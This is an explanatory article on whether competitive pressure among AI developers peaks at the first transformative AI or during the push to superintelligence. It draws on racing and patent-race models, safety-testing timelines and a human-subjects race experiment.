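# Whether AI race intensity peaks at first transformative AI or during the push to superintelligence

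## AI races, transformative AI and superintelligence

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable AI than their rivals, or to build it sooner. It worries people who work on AI safety because a competitor can pull ahead by skipping some of the time-consuming work of testing a system, securing it against theft and checking that it does what its makers intend. Much of the literature is about how strong the temptation to skip this work is and how to weaken it. A narrower question is when the temptation is strongest. It might peak when AI first transforms the economy and being first may look decisive. Or it might peak later, when AI does much of the research on its own successors, governments have stepped in, and a rival's superintelligence seems close.

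When race pressure peaks affects how a developer should use a lead. A company six months ahead can use those six months for safety only once. If rivals will press hardest near superintelligence, a company that slows down early may have no lead left when it most needs the time. If the pressure comes early and then eases, the lead is worth most at the start, because everyone will be able to slow down later. Views also differ on when extra time is useful at all. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner discusses a later delay of perhaps six months,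 when AI systems are already rapidly improving AI.

Governments face a similar problem. An agreement to go slowly helps most when competitors are most tempted to cut corners, but that is also when they have the strongest reasons to refuse it or to cheat. A government that can see this period coming can negotiate beforehand.

### Stages of one development

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. People tend to take the term to mean something milder, and Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers misunderstood it. Other writers define it differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)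 compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's requires radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power" but doesn't specify what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz's covers anything that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which would include the chatbots of several years ago.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Many writers use the term for roughly the stage that Karnofsky called transformative, but AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effect on society, so one could arrive well before the other. Thresholds for AGI vary too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the system with the most competent humans, a much stricter test than comparing it with an average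 worker. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor choose a definition. Most of the definitions describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. It differs from AGI in level of ability, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes from generality: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People nevertheless conflate AGI and superintelligence.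 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. This makes it hard to date the peak of a race. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes of "the race to AGI", but the decisive military advantage he describes comes from superintelligence.

The push to superintelligence is the period between the first transformative AI and superintelligence, when AI does much of the research on its successors. This period may be slow or fast. The fast version is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improving AI cause a rapid rise in capability. Writers also call this recursive self-improvement. AI systems help engineers design and train a better system, which then helps more with the next one. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop can run through chip quality and chip manufacturing capacity as well as software. Mateusz, a writer at the research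 group Convergence Analysis, places the start of the explosion at the point where AI replaces human intelligence as the main driver of AI progress. Developers can then run many fast copies of the same AI researcher.

Researchers disagree about how far the loop would go. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody agrees to slow down. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity eventually becoming bottlenecks.

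These terms describe gradual developments rather than sharp events. Capability grows continuously and unevenly, and a system can be far better than any human in one field while still doing routine work badly in another. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first popularized AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". A claim that competition peaks "at" transformative AI therefore refers to a period of months or years, whose start and end different authors define differently.

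### The competitors and what they hope to win

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) separates a corporate AI race from a military one between states, though discussions of "the AI race" often treat it as one contest. The corporate race runs both within countries and between them.

Companies in the same country compete for customers, investment and staff. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), whoever is first can expect a larger market share, better access to talent and data, and influence over industry standards. The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China also has many competitors, including ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Graylin, drawing on 35 years of building technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that Chinese firms fight each other for survival far more than they coordinate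 against the United States. Graylin also writes that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had invented until the company became famous in January 2025.

The same companies also compete abroad. MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models internationally, by Graylin's figures, and Chinese developers sell models nearly as capable as the best American ones for about a tenth of the price. Rivals also copy one another through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation can shrink a company's lead over a foreign rival even when the rival discovers nothing itself.

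States want growth and military strength, and they fear a rival who has more of both. The largest proposed prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would confer this advantage, and that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological gap that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

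It is doubtful that China wants to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that, in public at least, it is not obviously talking or behaving as if it does. Graylin thinks it wants instead to spread good-enough AI through factories, hospitals and developing economies. But a country can end up in a race without wanting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead, and that more conscientious ones may then lower their standards to keep up.

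### Races and arms races

An ordinary race has a finish line. The Americans won the space race, for example, by landing people on the Moon. In an arms race, each side tries to stay ahead, or at least to avoid falling behind, for as long as the rivalry lasts. We would expect competition to intensify as someone nears a finish line, but an arms race has none, and its pace depends on what each side learns about the other.

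Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line because knowledge leaks too fast. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later, although OpenAI had kept its methods secret. Competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked. For a lasting win, a state would have to conquer its rival, wreck its capacity for AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Graylin also denies that there is a finish line and adds two other kinds of race: an innovation race, which can have many winners, and a platform race, which depends on how many people build on a system. Graylin thinks the United States is running a sprint and an arms race while China pursues innovation and platforms.

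If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, the AI race would have a finish line. The years before it would still resemble an arms race, since every intermediate system brings in revenue and has military uses. Arbel and Tokson concede that self-improving AI is the one potential route to a durable lead, but only if its returns are exponential, which they doubt. Other critics accept that there is a finish line but deny that reaching it first would benefit the winner. One whom Mateusz quotes calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

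People can also race when the incentives do not reward it. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes this from racing that the incentives do reward, because people use "we have to win" to excuse imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination, and that excuse holds only if the payoffs really are those of a race. The timing of competitive pressure, though, depends largely on what competitors believe, since a government that is convinced there is a finish line will hurry towards it even if there is none.

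### Two views of when the pressure peaks

On the early-peak view, competitors are most willing to trade safety for speed as the first transformative AI approaches and arrives. At that point many companies are still in contention, the rewards of being first (customers, capital, standards and a head start on everything that follows) are still unclaimed, and nobody can tell how long a lead would last. The view combines arguments from writers who were discussing other things. For example, Sarah Kreps's chapter in the RAND collection places the main danger in the ambiguous period before AGI, but Kreps is writing about the risk that states will miscalculate about each other, not about how much safety they will give up.

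On the late-peak view, race pressure is greatest during the push to superintelligence. By then AI is speeding up AI research, so a lead of a few months could become a large lead in capability. States have also joined the race, and losing could mean permanent subordination. Aschenbrenner comes closest to stating this view outright, writing that "we face the greatest risks" if democracies and their rivals are nearly level during the intelligence explosion, each abandoning caution for fear of the other. His claim depends on the size of the lead, since he expects an unrestrained race if it is two months but thinks two years would leave room to slow down.

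The timing of the peak could also differ by competitor. Companies might feel the most pressure early, while they can still win new markets, and states might feel it later, when military dominance seems to be at stake. There may also be no single peak, with rivalry intensifying after each breakthrough and easing as others catch up. Arbel and Tokson describe an ongoing competition along many dimensions, which would fit that pattern, although they make no claim about timing.

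### Where AI stands in December 2026

People disagree about whether the first stage has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, and no test is generally accepted. Specialists interviewed by Information Age (2026) disputed the label. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, holds that AGI came years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than current systems do.

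The evidence of AI's ability is strong but uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, one of the tests OpenAI used to assess the model outside mathematics. In the same month, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

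The economy shows much less sign of transformative AI. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth for the quarter itself, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures are volatile. At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour doubles in about 33 years, which is too slow to amount to an industrial revolution in a decade. AI's effects may only be delayed, because new ideas have to pass through procurement, production and daily practice before they reach the statistics, a point that Rendall and colleagues credit to sceptics of rapid change. The same figures are equally compatible with transformative AI still being some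 way off.

A sign of the later stage has begun to appear. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this is starting to happen across the industry. Rendall and colleagues also see what are arguably the early stages of this loop in the work coding agents now do. If AI takes over much of AI research before it transforms the wider economy, the two possible peaks in competition could fall close together.

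## What race intensity means and what drives it

Race intensity is how much safety a competitor will give up for a better chance of being first. Safety here includes anything that makes a disaster less likely but takes time or resources, such as waiting until people understand a system better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. Skipping tests counts as racing when a company does it because a rival is about to launch, but not when it would have skipped them anyway out of carelessness.

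### Measuring intensity

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a measure that fits this definition. A lab's "hurdle" is the smallest reduction in the risk of catastrophe for which it would accept an extra month of delay. In an example with three labs, the hurdle is 8.3 points of cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added together) if they race and 0.25 points if a common rule sets the pace for all of them. The labs would therefore accept a month's delay that removed 5 points if they decided as a group, but each would refuse it if it had to decide alone.

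Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience. Another 0.5 come from each lab counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real lab's behaviour. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain that share. The model also gives each lab one hurdle for the whole period from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, so it can't show when within that period the pressure is highest.

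Outsiders can't observe a company's hurdle, but they can sometimes see how long it lets testers work before a release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects such periods from developers' own documents. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

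Testing time is at best a rough guide to race intensity. A company may give testers less time because a release is a small update, or because the company has done more of the testing itself. Testers also have problems unrelated to deadlines, including the rising cost of the computing power that good tests require.

### What people mistake for intensity

The speed of progress is a poor measure of race intensity, because a large change in how hard a lab pushes may have little effect on how fast its models improve. In Gan's example, a lab that halves the share of its computing power going to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing either way.

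Spending can also be misleading. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the result safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers can spend on both, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

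Race intensity depends partly on the number of competitors, but it can be low even when there are several. In Gan's model, three labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research when arriving early helps them win the prize, but only a third of one percent when a lottery awards it.

Hostile talk is an even weaker sign. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that this was a bluff and that the Soviet Union, which knew it was ahead, was developing its missiles fairly slowly. By 1961 it had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. The boast was little evidence of how hard the Soviets were racing, although it helped make the Americans race. Real hostility doesn't always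 lead to a race either. South Africa, on bad terms with both superpowers, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race.

Race intensity and danger can peak at different times, because danger depends on how hard a system is to make safe as well as on how much safety competitors give up. If safety research in Gan's example became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent, while each lab's hurdle would stay at 8.3 points. The chance of catastrophe would fall further, to 63 percent, if the labs didn't use some of the extra safety to go faster.

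### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that several later models extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a randomly assigned capability, $c$, then chooses a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so adding safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

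The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here $e$ is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues describe how high enmity might look in a government, where officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

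Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a team with a lead of 0.3 could take 30 percent of all possible precautions while its rival took none, and the two would still tie. The model doesn't include time, but we can convert a lead into months with some added assumptions. If complete safety took ten months of extra work, and each month added the same amount of safety, a lead of 0.3 would equal three months.

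Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability $s$. The follower gets $1 - e$ if it works, so the follower's expected payoff is $s(1 - e)$.

The follower can also try to win by taking fewer precautions. It starts $\Delta$ behind, so its safety has to be more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. Its best choice is just under $s - \Delta$, which is also its expected payoff, since it gets 1 if its own AI works. Undercutting the leader is worthwhile if

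$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e).$$

Subtracting $s$ from both sides and changing the signs gives $se > \Delta$, or

$$s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

Here $se$ is what the follower would gain by taking the leader's place at the same level of safety, and $\Delta$ is the safety it must give up to overtake the leader. If the leader's safety level is above $\Delta/e$, the gain exceeds the loss, and the follower undercuts it. At $\Delta/e$ or below, the follower gains nothing by undercutting. The leader already wins at $\Delta/e$, and going lower would only make its own AI more dangerous. It therefore chooses $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is greater than 1.

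The follower affects the outcome even though it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the follower's safety level is $1 - e$ times the leader's. If the leader's safety is less than complete, this ties the two teams' scores. The more capable team wins the tie, so the leader would lose the race if it became even slightly more careful.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting the leader win. At 0.6, both options give the follower 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

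With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. This follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will take any gamble that has some chance of working. The leader is secure only once the follower would have to give up all its precautions to overtake it. The formula gives these chances of disaster for other combinations:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
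|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A sensible team in this model can accept a 90 percent chance of disaster. It would prefer to be careful, but then a rival taking even fewer precautions would win.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams enter. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

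An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability are large. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Gan also finds that if each new lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is highest with three labs and falls as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

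Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster in the model. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, so that a team with a large enough lead can win even while taking every precaution. If neither team knows even its own capability, the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the chance is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. Teams that don't know their capabilities are careful because each might well win anyway, and cutting corners could then turn its win into a disaster. A team that knows it is weak is more willing to cut corners, so disaster becomes likely when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

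Lower enmity can reverse part of this result. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know each other's. Publishing capabilities helps here because a team often learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the team with the higher score will probably win but might not. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in score greatly increases the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only in very decisive races. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, and even closely matched teams become more careful.

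Decisiveness may change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily and working in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so rising enmity could explain much of the change.

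### What the formula implies about timing

Safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so intensity peaks when leads are smallest relative to what competitors fear from losing. The case for an early peak therefore rests mainly on small leads, while the case for a late peak rests mainly on enmity so high that even a good lead adds little safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that early on the leader has a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, and chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the lead and enmity both double by the late stage, safety stays at 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8 but the lead grows only to 0.3, safety falls to 0.375 and the race is most intense late. If the lead instead grows to 0.6, safety rises to 0.75 and the race is most intense early. Defenders of a late peak therefore need to show both that states will fear losing superintelligence more than companies fear losing a market, and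 that leads will grow proportionally less than fear does.

Enmity in the model can't exceed 1, so the higher fear starts, the less it can grow. If competitors' enmity is already 0.8 early in the race, it can rise by at most a quarter, and a lead that grew by more than a quarter would outweigh that increase.

How much a lead counts also depends on how long safety work takes. A three-month lead counts as 0.3 if complete safety takes ten months, but only 0.1 if it takes thirty. If superintelligence is much harder to make safe than earlier systems, a lead of the same length will cover a smaller share of that work.

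A narrow lead may not always be the most dangerous case, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can wait to use a technology until they learn how to reduce its risks. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high, so a bitter rival that has fallen far behind may be more reckless than the simple formula suggests.

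### What the model leaves out

The model has one finish line, and each team chooses its safety level once. Applying the formula to an early and a late stage treats them as separate races, even though the revenue and knowledge a company gains in the early stage could help it lead in the late one. Capabilities are also fixed, so a follower can't catch up by copying the leader, and a leader can't use its extra time to find easier ways to make AI safe.

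In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real company can cause one without having the world's best system. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this and find that both teams become less careful, because neither can protect itself through its own precautions alone. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's safety level can fall by half.

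The teams also can't make agreements or respond to each other's restraint, though some real competitors at least say they would like to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

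Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each stop developing AI and can see whether the other has stopped. If disaster is likely enough, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does. Both stop before the technology passes a certain point if they see each other's decisions immediately, but they may race until disaster strikes if the news arrives too slowly. Seeing the other firm's decision makes the race safer because a firm can then reward its rival's restraint, which it couldn't do if each firm chose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can also pause and start again. They always race if the risk of disaster is low, but at intermediate risk they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

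### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

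The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent treatment, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

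Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units in the 10 percent treatment, 27 in the 60 percent treatment and 7 in the 90 percent treatment. Participants still chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both high-risk treatments, compared with 64 percent in the low-risk one.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent. They found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent treatment, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Participants also chose among six gambles before the race, but their taste for risk in that task didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

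The rival's previous move mattered more than the maximum risk. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent lowered the odds by only about 17 percent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

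The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the regression that best supports it, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe. The result is barely significant ($p = 0.048$) and loses significance if the regression leaves out players' opening moves. The estimated effect reverses after rounds in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe. The effect of being behind is also hard to separate from that of past choices, because Unsafe moves put players ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

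Even the influence of the rival's last move depends somewhat on the method. Pham and colleagues also find it the best predictor, but in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, a player's own last move was the stronger predictor. People were less likely to choose Unsafe if they had just chosen it, and the effect of the rival's move narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$). Fernández Domingos and Han arrived at the findings about rivals and position by exploring the data after the original predictions had failed, and they caution that these findings don't establish cause and effect.

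Companies plausibly also copy their rivals' risks, since people commonly reciprocate in repeated games, but the effect is unlikely to be the same size. A person playing alone for £2 has no board, staff, regulator or reputation to consider. The setback in the game also hurts only the winner, so a player can escape it by losing, whereas a company or state can't escape a global AI disaster by coming second. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can even do better by deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival.

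Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. It also can't show whether people take more risks early or late in a race, because every round from the fifth on was equally likely to be the last and players never knew they were nearing the finish.

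## Competition in a race with an early and a late prize

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race for a single prize, but AI developers may be competing for two. The company that builds the first transformative AI wins customers, capital and influence, and then has to compete again for superintelligence. Companies that expect the second race will compete in the first partly to start the second in a better position. How hard they compete at each stage therefore depends on whether a lead in the first race carries over to the second.

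### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that two companies compete for an early prize worth 1 and then for a late prize worth 10. Let $q$ be the chance that the company that wins the early prize also wins the late one. To find out what the early contest is worth, start with the late one and work backwards. The early winner can expect $10q$ from the late contest and the early loser $10(1-q)$. Winning early is therefore worth

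$$1 + 10q - 10(1-q) = 1 + (2q-1)\times 10$$

more than losing early.

If $q$ is 0.9, the difference between winning and losing early is 9, and 8 of that comes from the late prize. The companies compete for transformative AI almost as hard as they would for superintelligence, and the late contest is then one-sided. If $q$ is 0.5, an early win gives no advantage later, so the difference is only 1. The companies compete mildly at first, then enter the contest for the late prize of 10 on equal terms. The most intense competition therefore comes earlier when an early lead is likely to last.

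A company would rather lose the early contest if $q$ is below 0.45. That could happen if the early winner paid for discoveries that its rival then copied cheaply.

The companies act on the $q$ they expect, which may be wrong. If they expect $q$ to be 0.9 but the leader's advantage soon disappears, they will race hard twice, first for 9 and then for 10.

The example leaves out the cost of competing and doesn't show why a lead would last. Economists studied both in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and only the first gets the patent. In these models, a firm's effort is the amount it spends on research, not the amount of safety it gives up. A company willing to spend more to go faster would probably give up more safety too, but not necessarily in proportion.

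### When a small lead ends the race

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been working on it. One firm can pursue the patent at a profit, but two firms would lose money if both kept going until the discovery. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

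This is surprising, because the follower would have an almost even chance of winning. But if both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it could expect to break even against a rival that never quit, and from then on it would certainly stay in the race. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit. It saves money by never starting, which is how the leader preempts it.

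A firm with a tiny lead can preempt its rival only if the rival can't overtake it. In a two-stage version, a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable one, and a less experienced firm may get there first by luck. Both firms may therefore compete through the first stage. When one completes it, the other drops out unless it has already built up enough experience. This is the clearest case of an early peak, since the preliminary invention earns nothing by itself but can decide who wins the race. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest treating completion of the first stage as a prize with a "fictitious patent value", which is how the late prize enters the early contest in the example above.

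In a third version, a follower can also overtake before the leader notices, because each firm sees its rival's progress one round late. Firms move zero, one or two steps per round, and moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. When the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both move two steps per round. If one falls two steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to one step per round. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes moves two steps, so the leader sometimes moves two steps in case the follower does.

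For example, suppose the patent is worth 100 and a fast round costs 20. If two firms are tied, each has expected winnings of 50, enough for two fast rounds but not three, so they are sure to race at full speed only over the last four steps. If the patent is worth 150, each can afford three fast rounds, and they are sure to race at full speed over the last six steps. A more valuable prize therefore makes firms start racing at full speed earlier.

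When firms learn of each other's progress faster, a smaller lead is enough to make a follower quit. Fudenberg and Koh give a similar reason why restraint in AI is harder to sustain when news travels slowly. A firm that cheats can build a larger lead if its rival takes longer to respond.

Preemption works only if the prize is too small for two competitors to profit. A firm that would profit even against a rival that never quits has no reason to drop out, and superintelligence may well be valuable enough for several companies to keep competing. In that case, a small lead at transformative AI wouldn't end the race, although a large one might still be hard to overcome.

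### Effort when rivals are level and when one is ahead

In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) model a race between two firms that can change their effort along the way. The race has two equally difficult stages, and completing the first earns nothing by itself. Extra spending raises a firm's chance of success, but with diminishing returns, and each firm knows at once when its rival completes a stage.

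The leader always works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both work harder, because the leader now has more to lose and the follower more to gain. Effort is higher when both firms have completed the first stage than at any other point, including the start, when they were also level.

The effect is less clear when one firm first pulls ahead. Being nearer the finish encourages the leader to speed up, but its rival may be discouraged, which lets the leader relax. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader usually sped up while the follower slowed down or quit.

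They also considered the effect of a government patent for completing the first stage, which would force the loser out. With some settings of the model, this made competition at the start more intense. If the leader instead licensed its first result to the follower, both firms would be level and one stage from the end, which is when the race is most intense. Distillation could have a similar effect on AI companies, except that the leader wouldn't be paid.

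Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also find that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calculated effort in a similar race with three stages, in which only the first firm to finish gets a prize. A firm's chance of completing a stage rises in proportion to its effort, and the cost rises with the square of effort. The table gives a firm's effort as a multiple of the value of the prize:

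| Stages the firm has left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

When rivals are level, they more than double their effort, from 0.299 at the start to 0.667 in the last stage. But a firm with one stage left makes only about a quarter of that last-stage effort if its rival still has three to go, and the rival makes almost no effort.

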